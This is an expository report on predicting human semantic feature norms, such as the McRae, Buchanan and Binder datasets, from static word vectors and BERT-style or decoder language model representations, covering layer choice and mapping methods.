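# Predicting human semantic feature norms from language model representations

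## Feature norms and word vectors

Thirty people described the word *knife* for the McRae feature norms, a dataset of how people describe common objects. Nineteen wrote that a knife is a utensil, 18 that it is found in kitchens, 16 that it is used with forks, 14 that it is dangerous and 11 that it is a weapon, according to the extract in Rosenfeld and Erk's *An analysis of property inference methods* (2022). Psychologists use the term *feature norms* for any dataset that records which features people list for words, or how strongly they rate given features as applying. The number of participants who list a feature for a word is that feature's *production frequency*.

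A language model also represents *knife*, but as a list of several hundred numbers that people can't interpret. This list, called a *word vector* or embedding, is derived from how the word is used in texts. In feature prediction, which some papers call property inference, researchers fit a function that computes a word's row of feature counts from its vector, using words for which they have both. They then apply the function to the vector of a word that no participant described.

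Rosenfeld and Erk explain the idea with a toy case. Suppose the norms cover *cat* and *truck* but not *dog*. *Dog* appears in contexts much more like those of *cat* than those of *truck*, so the function predicts that dogs have mostly the features of cats, such as being an animal, being a pet, having claws, and meowing. Both the correct features and the meowing come entirely from the resemblance between words, since the function has no feature data for *dog*.

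### What a word vector is

The simplest word vector is a row of counts. Someone takes a large body of text, chooses a set of context words, and counts how often each of them occurs near *cat*. Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015), in *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, set such a row beside the McRae entry for the same word:

| Row for *cat* | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words near it in text | dog: 4,516 | black: 3,124 | animal: 2,480 | book: 1,500 |
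| Features people listed | has fur: 22 | an animal: 21 | a pet: 17 | has wheels: 0 |

Both rows are lists of numbers about cats. They differ only in their columns, which are neighbouring words in the upper row and things people say about cats in the lower row.

Words that appear near the same other words get similar rows. Sentences about cats tend to mention owners, food and vets, and so do sentences about dogs, so the two words have high counts in many of the same columns, while *truck* has its high counts in other columns. Researchers usually measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. For rows of counts, the result ranges from 0, when no column is nonzero in both rows, to 1, when the rows are proportional. The same formula works on rows of features,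 so researchers can check whether two words that are used similarly in text are also described similarly by people.

Rows of raw counts are long (Făgărășan and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent content words of Wikipedia as columns), and later methods compress them. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used programs of the 2010s, typically give each word about 300 numbers. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the dimensions of a compressed vector lack the readable labels of the old count vectors, in which each dimension stood for a context word. Words that occur in similar contexts still lie close together.

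Word2vec and GloVe give each word one *static vector*, which is the same wherever the word occurs. Language models such as BERT produce *token vectors*, one for each occurrence of a word. The *hose* used to water flowers and the *hose* worn on the legs have different token vectors but the same static vector. Feature norms mostly describe words rather than single occurrences, so a researcher using BERT needs a *type vector*, a single vector for the whole word, which can be made by averaging the word's token vectors from many sentences. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions with Interpretable Contextual Embedding Spaces*, fit their function on type vectors and then apply it to token vectors to predict features for a word as used in a particular sentence.

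### Fitting the function and testing it

The usual tool is regression, the statistical method of predicting one quantity from others, as an estate agent might predict a price from floor area and number of rooms. Here the inputs are the entries of the word vector and the output is the production frequency of one feature, say *is dangerous*. In the linear case the prediction is a weighted sum:

predicted value = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

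The x's are the entries of the vector and d is its length. The researcher chooses the constant b and the weights w that bring the predictions closest to the real counts for the words in the training set. Each feature needs its own weights. X is the table of vectors, with a row for each of n words and d columns. Y is the table of norms, with the same n rows and a column for each of m features. The researcher wants a function that takes the d numbers in each row of X and predicts the m numbers in the same row of Y as closely as possible.

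A plain linear mapping from 300-number vectors to all 2,526 McRae features has more than 750,000 weights, and Făgărășan and colleagues had only 400 words to fit them. A mapping with so many weights can reproduce the features of its training words almost perfectly and still be useless for any other word. Researchers therefore constrain the mapping and test it on *held-out* words, whose features were not used to fit it. Făgărășan and colleagues chose their 400 training words at random and tested on the remaining 138, leaving out three McRae words (*axe*, *armour* and *dunebuggy*) that had no word2vec vector. Herasimchyk and colleagues use a common alternative, ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the words into ten parts and predict the features of each part with a mapping fitted to the other nine, which gives a held-out prediction for every word.

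### Why researchers do this

One reason to predict feature norms from text is that collecting them is expensive and laborious. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) describes a set collected in Cambridge. Participants earned £6 for describing 30 words in a session of about an hour, and each word needed 30 participants, so each word took about one paid hour. Sorting the answers is a bigger burden than paying the fees. Somebody has to decide that "lives in the sea", "lives in the ocean" and "is marine" are one feature, and make thousands of similar decisions consistently across the whole set. Psychologists use norms to choose words for experiments on memory and naming, and to study aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They want norms for far more words than anyone has covered. A function that predicted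 plausible features for each word from text alone would save most of the work of collecting them.

The other main reason to predict feature norms is to interpret the vectors. Nobody can say what the 217th number in a word2vec vector stands for, but anyone can understand *is a utensil*. Researchers have therefore used feature prediction to test whether vectors reflect what category a thing belongs to, what it looks like or what people do with it. Rosenfeld and Erk suggest that translating vectors into features would also help to explain a model's decision, such as rejecting a loan application, in terms that people can follow. Correct predictions are enough for a psychologist who wants more norms, but someone who wants to know what a vector contains must also show that correct predictions reveal it. Herasimchyk and colleagues dispute that they do.

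Făgărășan and colleagues wanted instead to give text-based word vectors some connection to perception by mapping them to feature norms. Vectors built from text relate words only to other words, and critics of such models object that human word meaning also draws on seeing and handling things. The paper treats feature norms as a stand-in for perception because participants draw on that experience when they write, for example, that a cucumber is green and long.

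### How people made the norms

The McRae norms, published in 2005, cover 541 concrete nouns for living and non-living things and draw on answers from about 725 people. Participants wrote down the features of each word they saw. Their instructions, which later projects reused, were to describe what the thing looks, sounds or tastes like, what it consists of, what it is for and where it comes from, and to work reasonably quickly. The instructions included *duck* as a worked example, with features such as "waddles", "lays eggs" and "is edible".

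McRae's team then normalised the raw answers in a procedure that Devereux and colleagues describe. They split composite answers, so that "has four wheels" yields both *has four wheels* and *has wheels*, and "is green or red" yields *is green* and *is red*. They removed adverbs such as "really" and "very", and dropped any feature that fewer than five of the 30 participants had given for a word. This left 2,526 distinct features and 7,259 word-feature pairs, with between 6 and 26 features per word. To turn this into a matrix, researchers give each word a row and each feature a column, enter the production frequency for each pair, and put a zero everywhere else. The full matrix has about 1.37 million cells, and about 99.5 percent of them are zero. This report calls norms made from free listing *sparse norms*.

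Two smaller projects used much the same method. Vinson and Vigliocco (2008), in *Semantic feature production norms for a large set of objects and events*, added words for events, which nobody had normed before. Their 456 words comprise 169 nouns for objects, 71 nouns for events and 216 verbs, and participants saw each with an article or particle ("the blink", "to blink") so that they knew which part of speech to describe. About 280 students at the University of Wisconsin took part, 20 to a word. Three English speakers had to agree unanimously before the researchers merged two answers as synonyms or split one answer in two. Instead of a threshold for each word, they discarded features with a total count below nine across all the words, and this left 1,029. A feature that only one person gave for a word can therefore survive if it is common elsewhere. For the verb *chirp*, all 20 participants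 listed *bird* and 17 listed *noise*, but the entry also includes *summer*, *annoy* and *feather*, with one mention each. (Rosenfeld and Erk, who reprint the entry, give the number of participants as 30.)

The CSLB norms cover 638 concrete nouns. Most are also in McRae's list, but the norms omit words that British participants would not know, such as *chickadee* and *caribou*. They keep every feature with at least two mentions, so users can choose a stricter threshold. They also make it possible to compare two groups of people who did nearly the same task, which is rare in this field. For 415 shared words, with the threshold set at five in both datasets and category labels such as *is a bird* left out, Devereux and colleagues found an average of 14.4 features per word in their norms and 12.2 in McRae's. The number of features per word correlated at only 0.35 between the two datasets. The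 datasets agreed better on which words are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between their pairwise similarities. Some of the difference must come from the processing and the choice of words, but a mapping fitted to one of these datasets is still fitted to norms that change when other people provide the answers.

To cover a wide range of words, Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell (2019), in *English semantic feature production norms*, collected answers for 1,914 new words through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 30 usable answers per word. They discarded about 2 percent of the submissions, mostly text pasted from Wikipedia or online dictionaries. They combined the rest with their own earlier norms for 1,808 words and with the McRae and Vinson-Vigliocco lists. The combined set has 4,436 words, many of them abstract. About 70 percent are nouns, 15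 percent adjectives and 12 percent verbs.

The larger difference from McRae is what counts as a feature. Buchanan and colleagues treat each word of an answer as a separate feature. "Four legs" becomes two features, and "found in kitchens" becomes *found* and *kitchen*, an example Chronis and colleagues give. Buchanan and colleagues also reduce words to their roots, so that *leave*, *leaving* and *left* count as one feature. For their own words, they keep the features that at least 16 percent of participants gave, plus the top five for each word even if these fall below that level. The cells hold percentages of participants because the number of participants varies by word. Splitting the answers makes features recur across more words, but it loses the relation between the thing and the feature. For example, a reader who sees *kitchen* listed for *knife* can't tell whether a knife is a kitchen,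 has one or is found in one.

Buchanan and colleagues worried that such lists might repeat free association, where people name the first word that comes to mind. They found that 37 percent of the word-feature pairs in the combined dataset also appear in a large set of association norms. The rate was 52 percent for their own words, 24 percent for McRae's and 15 percent for Vinson and Vigliocco's. They attributed their higher rate to the adjectives and other parts of speech in their set, which overlap more with associations than nouns and verbs do.

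Chronis and colleagues count 3,981 features in the Buchanan norms. Herasimchyk and colleagues give the same number but use a matrix with 11,443 columns and do not explain the difference. The layout of the data file may explain it, because the file lists each feature twice, once as the participant wrote it and once as a root. Buchanan and colleagues count 48,925 pairs of word and written form in their own part of the data, but only 24,449 after merging forms that share a root. The 3,981 total fits the root forms that Chronis and colleagues describe, so the 11,443 columns are most likely the written forms, with *leave*, *leaving* and *left* in separate columns. If so, two papers can both report results on "the Buchanan norms" while predicting different sets of features.

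The Binder norms were collected through ratings rather than free listing. In *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* (2016), Binder, Conant and colleagues object that the features in traditional theories are themselves complex concepts, so nobody knows which of them are basic. For example, learning that a knife is a weapon helps only someone who already knows what a weapon is. They instead used neuroscience to choose 65 features that correspond to kinds of experience the brain is known to process, among them *Vision*, *Taste*, *Pain*, *UpperLimb*, *Duration*, *Social* and *Harm*. Participants answered a question about each feature on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 6, "very much". *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features* quotes one question from an early round with 242 words, about how far people think of a chair as having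 a fixed location, as on a map. About 30 people rated each word in that round, and the published value is their average. According to *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, 1,743 people contributed to the full dataset.

The dataset has 535 words, including *irony*, *gratitude* and *semester* as well as names of objects. *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics* divides them into 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives. A few questions make no sense for some words (an adjective cannot be *Caused*), and the file marks these cells as not applicable. Some researchers drop the three affected features and use the other 62. Norms like these, in which every word has a rating on every feature, are called *dense norms*.

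| | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 541 concrete nouns | 4,436 of all open classes | 535 nouns, verbs and adjectives |
| Features | 2,526 phrases | 3,981 single words (11,443 columns in some work) | 65 fixed scales |
| Who chose the features | participants | participants | researchers |
| A cell holds | number of people out of 30 | percentage of people | mean rating, 0 to 6 |
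| Cells above zero | 0.5% | under 0.4% | practically all |

### A zero does not mean that the feature is false

In the McRae norms, no participant mentioned that a cat has teeth, so the cell for *has teeth* in the row for *cat* holds a zero, just like the cell for *has wheels*. Făgărășan and colleagues give this example and conclude that a zero means the feature was not among the most salient ones, though it may still be true of the concept.

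People leave out true features for several reasons. They work quickly and write down what comes to mind. They favour features that distinguish a thing from similar things, and rarely list those that nearly everything has. Buchanan and colleagues cite the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's suggestion that participants imagine a particular example, such as their own dog, and describe it. They also warn against treating a feature list as an exact copy of a concept in memory. Processing the answers then turns some listed features into zeros. In the preprocessed CSLB answers, four people wrote that a turtle has flippers. That is enough for the CSLB norms to include the feature, but a five-person threshold like McRae's would turn it into a zero.

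Asking people about features directly shows how many true ones are missing. When asked, people agree that a giraffe and a swan have long necks, and many had already listed the feature. Most also agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks, though hardly anyone lists the feature for them. Asking about every pair is rarely practical, since the number of questions is the number of words times the number of features. In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected features for 786 concrete nouns from people and kept a sample of about 8,200. They then had an open language model, Flan-T5 XXL, judge each of the 6.4 million word-feature pairs that participants had left empty. They added a feature to a word only if Flan-T5 XXL answered "true" and OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed. This raised the average number of features per word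 from about 20 to about 700.

That number should be treated with some caution. The researchers chose this procedure by testing models on 6,122 pairs on which all their human judges had agreed, and it separated true from false very well on those pairs. However, people disagreed about roughly 40 percent of the pairs they judged, and those pairs have no right answer to test against. Flan-T5 also tended to say "true" too readily, and it is unclear how much the second check, by GPT-4o, corrected this. The paper reports that Flan-T5 accepted 534,010 pairs, or 679 per word. If the final average is about 700, GPT-4o can have rejected very few of them.

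Even so, the added features capture something about how people judge similarity. Suresh and colleagues picked 1,424 triplets of words for which the original and the completed matrix implied opposite answers about which of two words is more like a third. In the original matrix, for example, *accordion* was closer to *geyser* than to *flute*, while in the completed one it was closer to *flute*. The majority of 31 students agreed with the completed matrix on 86 percent of the triplets. This shows that where the two matrices disagree, the zeros from the listing task are usually misleading. It doesn't measure how good the original norms are in general, because the researchers selected the triplets on which the matrices disagreed most.

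Some predictions that are scored as errors are correct, because participants don't list every true feature. For example, Făgărășan and colleagues' mapping predicted that seaweed lives in water, which no participant had listed. Dense norms largely avoid this problem. Binder's participants answered every question for every word, so a low rating reflects a judgment rather than an omission, and predicting a high rating in its place is a real error.

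### Most features belong to a single word

The columns of a sparse matrix, like its rows, have few filled cells. Herasimchyk and colleagues report that 67 percent of the McRae features and 37 percent of the Buchanan features occur with only one word. The shares that occur with one or two words are 80 and 52 percent.

No mapping that learns from other words' rows can predict a feature that only one word has, whatever vectors or regression method it uses. If that word is held out, the training set has no example of the feature, and if it is in the training set, there is no test word on which to check whether the mapping learned the feature. In Făgărășan and colleagues' experiment, 18.8 percent of all features belonged to no training word, about as expected when a quarter of the words are held out and two thirds of the features belong to a single word. In the McRae norms as a whole, about 1,700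 features occur just once, and they account for nearly a quarter of the 7,259 filled cells.

Most of this rarity is an artifact of the norms, and some of it comes from the choice of words. *Dandelion* is the only flower among McRae's 541 nouns, so *is a flower* looks unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues added *buttercup*, *daisy*, *sunflower* and *pansy* to the CSLB list, and tried to include at least one closely related word for every other word too. Over the words shared with McRae's norms, theirs have fewer features per word that occur with only one or two words (3.4 against 4.1 in McRae's) and more that occur with three or more (11 against 8.2).

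The listing task accounts for much of the rest. In the human answers that Suresh and colleagues collected, 78 percent of the features applied to only one word, but this fell to 5 percent after language models checked the word-feature pairs that people had left blank.

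## Which vectors are taken from the model

Researchers predict feature norms from either static vectors or type vectors built from a model such as BERT. Both methods involve choices that affect the predictions.

### Static vectors

Raw counts make poor vectors because common words dominate them. *The* and *have* occur near almost every noun, so their high counts reveal little about *cat*. Researchers therefore replace each count with a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The usual choice is pointwise mutual information:

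PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of word pairs in the text that consist of the word w and the context word c. P(w) and P(c) are the shares of w and c taken separately. Negative values are unreliable for rare words, so researchers usually set them to zero. They then compress the table with singular value decomposition, which replaces thousands of columns with a few hundred weighted sums of those columns while losing as little of the variation as possible.

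Word2vec produces short vectors without building the table. Its skip-gram version starts with random vectors and goes through the text word by word. For each word w and each neighbour c within a window of a few words, it adjusts the vectors to increase this quantity:

log σ(v_w · u_c) + Σ log σ(−v_w · u_n), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here v_w is the vector of w, u_c is a second vector for c that is used when c is a neighbour, and the sum is over several randomly drawn words n. The first term grows as v_w becomes more aligned with the vector of the real neighbour, and the sum grows as v_w becomes less aligned with the vectors of the random words. After training, researchers keep the v vectors.

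The window size affects how well the vectors capture similarity and relatedness. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, trained skip-gram vectors on 2.46 billion words of Wikipedia with windows of one and five words. The narrow-window vectors agreed better with human ratings of similarity, which are high for *coffee* and *tea*, while the wide-window vectors agreed better with most ratings of relatedness, which are high for *coffee* and *cup*. Narrow windows are probably better for feature prediction, because coffee shares many more features with tea than with a cup.

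GloVe again uses co-occurrence counts, fitting its vectors so that v_w · u_c, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of how often w and c occur together. Chronis and colleagues used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors as a static baseline, pretrained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news text.

All these methods give the verb *run* and the noun *run* the same vector. Xue and colleagues separated them by attaching a part-of-speech label to every word before training. This raised the correlation with human ratings of verb similarity by 0.016 to 0.033, depending on the settings, and made little difference for nouns. Most of the gain disappeared when they averaged each word's vectors back into one. Sharing a vector should therefore matter little for the McRae norms, which contain only nouns, and somewhat more for the Buchanan and Binder norms.

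### Averaging over occurrences

BERT first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. These vectors make up layer 0. Each later layer uses a mechanism called attention to compute a new vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors for all tokens in the sentence. BERT-base has 12 such layers with 768 numbers per vector, and BERT-large has 24 layers with 1,024. Each occurrence of *knife* therefore has 13 vectors in BERT-base, counting layer 0.

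To get a type vector, Chronis and colleagues collect up to 200 occurrences of a word in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. They run BERT-base on the sentences, take the word's vector from one layer in each sentence, and average these vectors.

Averaging a word's BERT vectors over sentences is much slower than giving BERT the word by itself, but it can give better results. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, found that the averaged vectors matched human ratings of word similarity and relatedness much more closely. They suggest that a lone word is an unnatural input, which probably never appeared in BERT's training. More sentences also helped. BERT-base vectors reached a correlation of 0.457 on the similarity ratings of SimLex-999 with about five sentences per word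 and 0.513 with about 500, compared with 0.442 for Word2vec and 0.371 for GloVe.

Averaging a word's token vectors discards whatever differs from one sentence to the next. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that a single static vector explains on average less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's token vectors, in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. For feature norms, this loss matters less than it might seem, because participants also described the words without a sentence.

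Which sentences go into the average matters more. Turton, Smith and Vinson (2021), in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, predicted the Binder ratings from averages over 250 random sentences. They then repeated the experiment with ten sentences per word, hand-picked to match the sense participants seemed to have had in mind. The ratings for *arm*, for instance, fit a limb and not a weapon. The scores below are R², the share of variance in the ratings that the predictions account for, at each model's best layer.

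| Model | 250 random sentences | 10 chosen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.679 | 0.729 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.674 | 0.741 |
| XLNet-large | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.616 | 0.643 |

For BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, the gain from choosing sentences is larger than any difference between the three models. However, Turton and colleagues inferred the intended sense from the ratings they were trying to predict, which is impossible for words without ratings. The right-hand column therefore shows how much removing unwanted senses improves predictions, but it can't be used to estimate accuracy on new words.

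### Several vectors for one word

Clustering can keep a word's senses apart without choosing sentences by hand. Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, sampled up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus and grouped the word's token vectors with K-means. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats. The K centres then represent the word. For *asylum*, most occurrences concern political refuge, and a smaller group concerns psychiatric institutions. Only the smaller group resembles *madhouse*, and averaging all the vectors together would largely hide that resemblance.

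Chronis and Erk compared two words by their closest pair of cluster centres. They tried every layer of BERT-base with one to ten clusters, and five clusters at layer 8 best matched the similarity ratings in SimLex-999, with a correlation of 0.608. Chronis and colleagues used this setting for feature prediction, so the choice of layer 8 was originally based on similarity ratings, not feature norms. Chronis and Erk number the 12 layers from 0 to 11, so their layer 8 is the ninth layer, while Turton and colleagues use 0 for the stored input vectors, which makes their layer 8 the eighth.

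In training, each of the five centres for a word such as *ring* counts as an example with the full feature row of *ring*, even if the listed features fit only one of its senses. This adds noise, and clustering mostly improves norm prediction only slightly. Chronis and colleagues measured the effect by mean average precision (MAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how high the listed features rank in the prediction. With partial least squares regression, the linear mapping they recommend for sparse norms, clustering raised the score on the Buchanan norms from 0.29 to 0.37. On the McRae norms it scored 0.33, about the same as the plain average (0.34). GloVe vectors scored 0.23 on Buchanan and 0.33 on McRae, so for concrete nouns, running BERT on 200 sentences per word gave almost no improvement.

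### Split words and the layer 0 shortcut

BERT splits words outside its limited vocabulary into pieces. Stanford lecture slides give the example of *kitten*, split into *kit* and *ten*. Each piece has its own vector at every layer, and researchers usually average these vectors. Bommasani and colleagues also tried using the last piece's vector and taking the smallest or largest value in each position across the pieces, but the mean did best. On the Binder ratings, the choice makes little difference for BERT-base. Turton and colleagues report an R² of 0.657 with the first piece, 0.671 with the last and 0.667 with the mean.

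Herasimchyk and colleagues don't collect sentences. They take each word's vector from BERT's layer 0, averaging over the pieces if the word is split. They call these type-level vectors, citing Chronis and colleagues, but they have little in common with the vectors Chronis and colleagues use. Layer 0 comes before any attention, so its vectors are in effect static, and *bank* has the same vector beside *river* as beside *loan*.

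The shortcut leaves out even more when a word is split into pieces. The layer 0 vector for *kitten* is the average of the vectors for two pieces that also occur in unrelated words. Only BERT's later layers combine them into a representation of a young cat. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) offers some evidence from factual questions. When the name in a question was split into several pieces, accuracy fell for fastText, a static method that averaged the pieces, but stayed stable for BERT.

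Herasimchyk and colleagues acknowledge that they used only layer 0, and argue that their central claims concern the norms and the mapping methods more than the vectors. That argument is reasonable for the tests that don't use BERT, but their BERT scores may not be the best that BERT can do.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, also use layer 0 and question whether deeper vectors still belong to particular words. They found that by the middle layers, a token's vector had become much less similar to its own layer 0 vector. But a vector has to change if context is to have any effect, so this doesn't show that it has stopped representing the word. Ethayarajh found that two occurrences of the same word still have more similar vectors than two different words do, though the difference shrinks in the upper layers. Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences should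 also cancel much of what the neighbouring words contribute.

### Models that read from left to right

BERT is an *encoder*, a model in which every token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. GPT-2 and most current chatbots are *decoders*, which learn to predict the next token. Each token's vector in a decoder can draw only on that token and the ones before it, because otherwise the model could copy the answer. A decoder therefore computes the same vector for *bat* in "The bat flew out of the cave" and "The bat cracked when he hit the ball", since only "The" precedes it in both. For this reason, Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues (2025), who present the feature-prediction software *semantic-features*, consider models like GPT-2 poorly suited to the task and offer BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in their online demo.

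The same restriction affects split words. In GPT-2, the vector for the first piece of a word contains no information about the rest of it, and only the last piece's vector is computed from the whole word. With GPT-2 small, Turton and colleagues got an R² of 0.520 from the first piece's vector, 0.591 from the mean of the pieces' vectors and 0.615 from the last piece's vector.

A decoder's upper layers prepare the prediction of the next word. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, averaged GPT-2 medium's vectors over up to 500 sentences per word, both at the word and at the token just before it. Vectors taken at the word correlated best with human ratings of relatedness at layer 6 of 24 (0.730), while those taken just before it did so at layer 23 (0.409). A decoder's last-layer vector for *knife* therefore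 largely represents whatever comes after that word.

Averaging over many sentences helps somewhat, because the words before *banana* include *peel* and *ripe*, but it can't recover the words that follow. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, proposed giving the model the text twice and taking the vectors from the second copy, where every token can draw on the complete first copy. They tested this on sentences with the same beginning and different endings, such as "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". In the second copy, the vectors for the shared beginning reflected the different endings.

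Repeating the text raised the average score of the decoder Mistral-7B on a standard set of text comparison tasks by nearly 10 points without further training, but by only about 0.7 after fine-tuning for such tasks. Springer and colleagues also tested a common alternative, the last token's vector, which can draw on the entire text. This method failed when they added one random token to the end. All these tests used sentences or longer texts, so the benefit for feature norms remains to be measured.

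Another remedy is to put the word at the end of a question. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", so that everything but the question mark comes before the word. They compared this template with the word alone and with an average over 50 sentences from web text. Their ten models include five recent decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters: Mistral-24B, Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Both kinds of context gave better predictions than the word alone for every variable they tested. The 50 sentences did slightly better than the template, but Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the difference justifies the extra computing in large studies.

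### Which layer gives the best predictions

Studies of word similarity initially suggested that the early layers work best. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, concluded that the lower layers carry more knowledge about words in general, though this knowledge is spread over several layers. Bommasani and colleagues likewise found the first quarter of the layers best, but the best layer changed as they averaged over more sentences. For BERT-large on SimLex-999, it was layer 1 with about 50 sentences per word and layer 15 with about 500. Upper-layer vectors vary more with context, so they need more sentences for a stable average.

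In an early study of the question with human-rated features, Turton and colleagues trained a small neural network for every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2 to predict each of the 65 Binder features, and tested it on held-out words in 20-fold cross-validation. Scores generally rose with depth and then dropped before the final layer, peaking earlier in XLNet than in BERT. In BERT-base, most features were predicted best from the later layers, and a smaller group from the middle layers. These groups matched Binder's own categories, such as vision and audition, no better than chance.

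Choosing the best layer separately for each feature raised BERT-large's average R² from 0.679 to 0.692. This small gain may be partly luck, because the highest of 25 noisy scores is usually somewhat too high.

The study by Tikhomirova and Wulff, from January 2026, is far larger. It covers 9,966 words and 58 variables, including ratings of emotion, concreteness and sensory experience, the age at which people learn a word, and the time they take to recognise it. (Sixteen of the variables, on word frequency and variety of contexts, come from text and not from participants.) Besides the decoders, it includes five encoders with 24 layers each: BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-v3, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3. For each variable, model, layer and type of vector, Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted a linear regression to random sets of 4,000 words and tested it on held-out words. They repeated the procedure with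 the human values shuffled among the words, and used the difference as their main score:

selectivity = R² with the real values − R² with shuffled values

They found four things:

- Context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 compared with the word alone.
- With context, scores stayed at 80 to 90 percent of their peak through much of the network, so the exact layer often matters little.
- Selectivity never peaked in the final layer, for any variable in any model.
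- Word frequency and similar properties peaked earlier than emotion and concreteness, in much the same order across models.

In encoders, the share of peaks in late layers depends heavily on the score. The last fifth of the layers contained 7 percent of the peaks by selectivity but 30 percent by plain R², more than the 20 percent expected by chance. In decoders it contained under 1 percent by either score. Selectivity is the R² on real values minus the R² on shuffled ones, which may explain the difference. The R² on shuffled values is negative, because a regression fitted to noise predicts worse than a constant, so subtracting it raises the score. For example, a layer with an R² of 0.5 on real values and −0.2 on shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.7. The increase is larger for layers in which the regression overfits more.

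This removes most of the apparent conflict with Turton and colleagues, who used plain R² and found BERT's later layers best. In both studies, scores generally dropped before the end of the network, and Tikhomirova and Wulff challenge the default use of the last layer. The order of the peaks is also consistent, since Binder's features describe kinds of experience, and experiential properties were among the later to peak in the larger study. However, the studies agree only broadly, because few of the 58 variables resemble Binder's features. None resembles a McRae feature such as *is a utensil*, so the best layer for sparse norms could be different.

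Early layers work best for word similarity, probably because of how similarity is measured. Cosine similarity counts all directions equally, including those that mostly reflect the surrounding sentence. A regression can give those directions little weight and use the rest.

These results do not show where a model stores a feature. Layer 0 already has a distinct vector for every unsplit word, so a lookup table could assign each of these words its correct features from layer 0 alone. Layers differ in how well their vectors are arranged for a simple regression, which depends on whether words with high ratings for *Taste* lie in a common direction that also works for new words. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore treat a low score as a sign that information is harder to reach, not that it is absent. A high score at layer 15 does not locate the knowledge either, because it may be stored in the weights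 of any earlier layer that helped to compute the vector. A high score also does not show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers would have to alter the vectors or weights at a given layer and see whether the model's answers about taste change, which neither study attempted.

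## How the mapping is learned

Once every word has a vector, researchers choose a function that predicts a word's features from its vector. The choices range from a sum a person could work out by hand to neural networks with millions of weights. Most norms cover only a few hundred words, which limits how flexible the function can usefully be.

### Adding up the features of similar words

Brendan Johns and Michael Jones proposed the oldest of these methods in 2012, as a model of how people learn a word's meaning from context. It builds on a theory of memory in which, as Rosenfeld and Erk explain, people transfer properties from familiar words to unfamiliar ones that fit the same contexts. To predict the value of feature q for a new word e, the method takes each known word c, raises its cosine similarity with e to a power λ, multiplies the result by c's own value for the feature, and adds up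 these products:

v_q(e) = Σ_c v_q(c) · cos(c, e)^λ

Suppose that *dog* is the new word and that there are only two known words. *Cat* has a similarity of 0.8 to *dog* and a count of 22 for *has fur*, while *truck* has a similarity of 0.2 and a count of 25 for *has wheels*. (Of these numbers, only the 22 comes from real norms.)

| | Weight of *cat* | Weight of *truck* | Prediction for *has fur* | Prediction for *has wheels* |
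|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17.6 | 5 |
| λ = 5 | 0.328 | 0.0003 | 7.2 | 0.008 |

Raising λ from 1 to 5 increases the ratio of the fur value to the wheels value from 3.5 to about 900, because taking the fifth power shrinks 0.2 much more than 0.8. The fur value itself drops from 17.6 to 7.2, but this doesn't matter because only the ranking of the features counts. Dividing the second row by the total weight gives 22.0 for fur and 0.02 for wheels, which is almost the same as the row for *cat*.

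Reducing the influence of distant words matters more when there are many of them. With ten animals like *cat* and a hundred vehicles like *truck*, λ = 1 would give *dog* a total of 176 for fur and 500 for wheels. With λ = 5, the totals would be 72 for fur and 0.8 for wheels.

The best λ depends on how widely the similarities are spread. In some vector spaces, nearly all words are fairly similar to each other. If two known words have cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 with the new word, the closer one gets about twice the weight of the other at λ = 5 and about 800 times the weight at λ = 50. This is probably why Rosenfeld and Erk tried values from 1 to 1,000.

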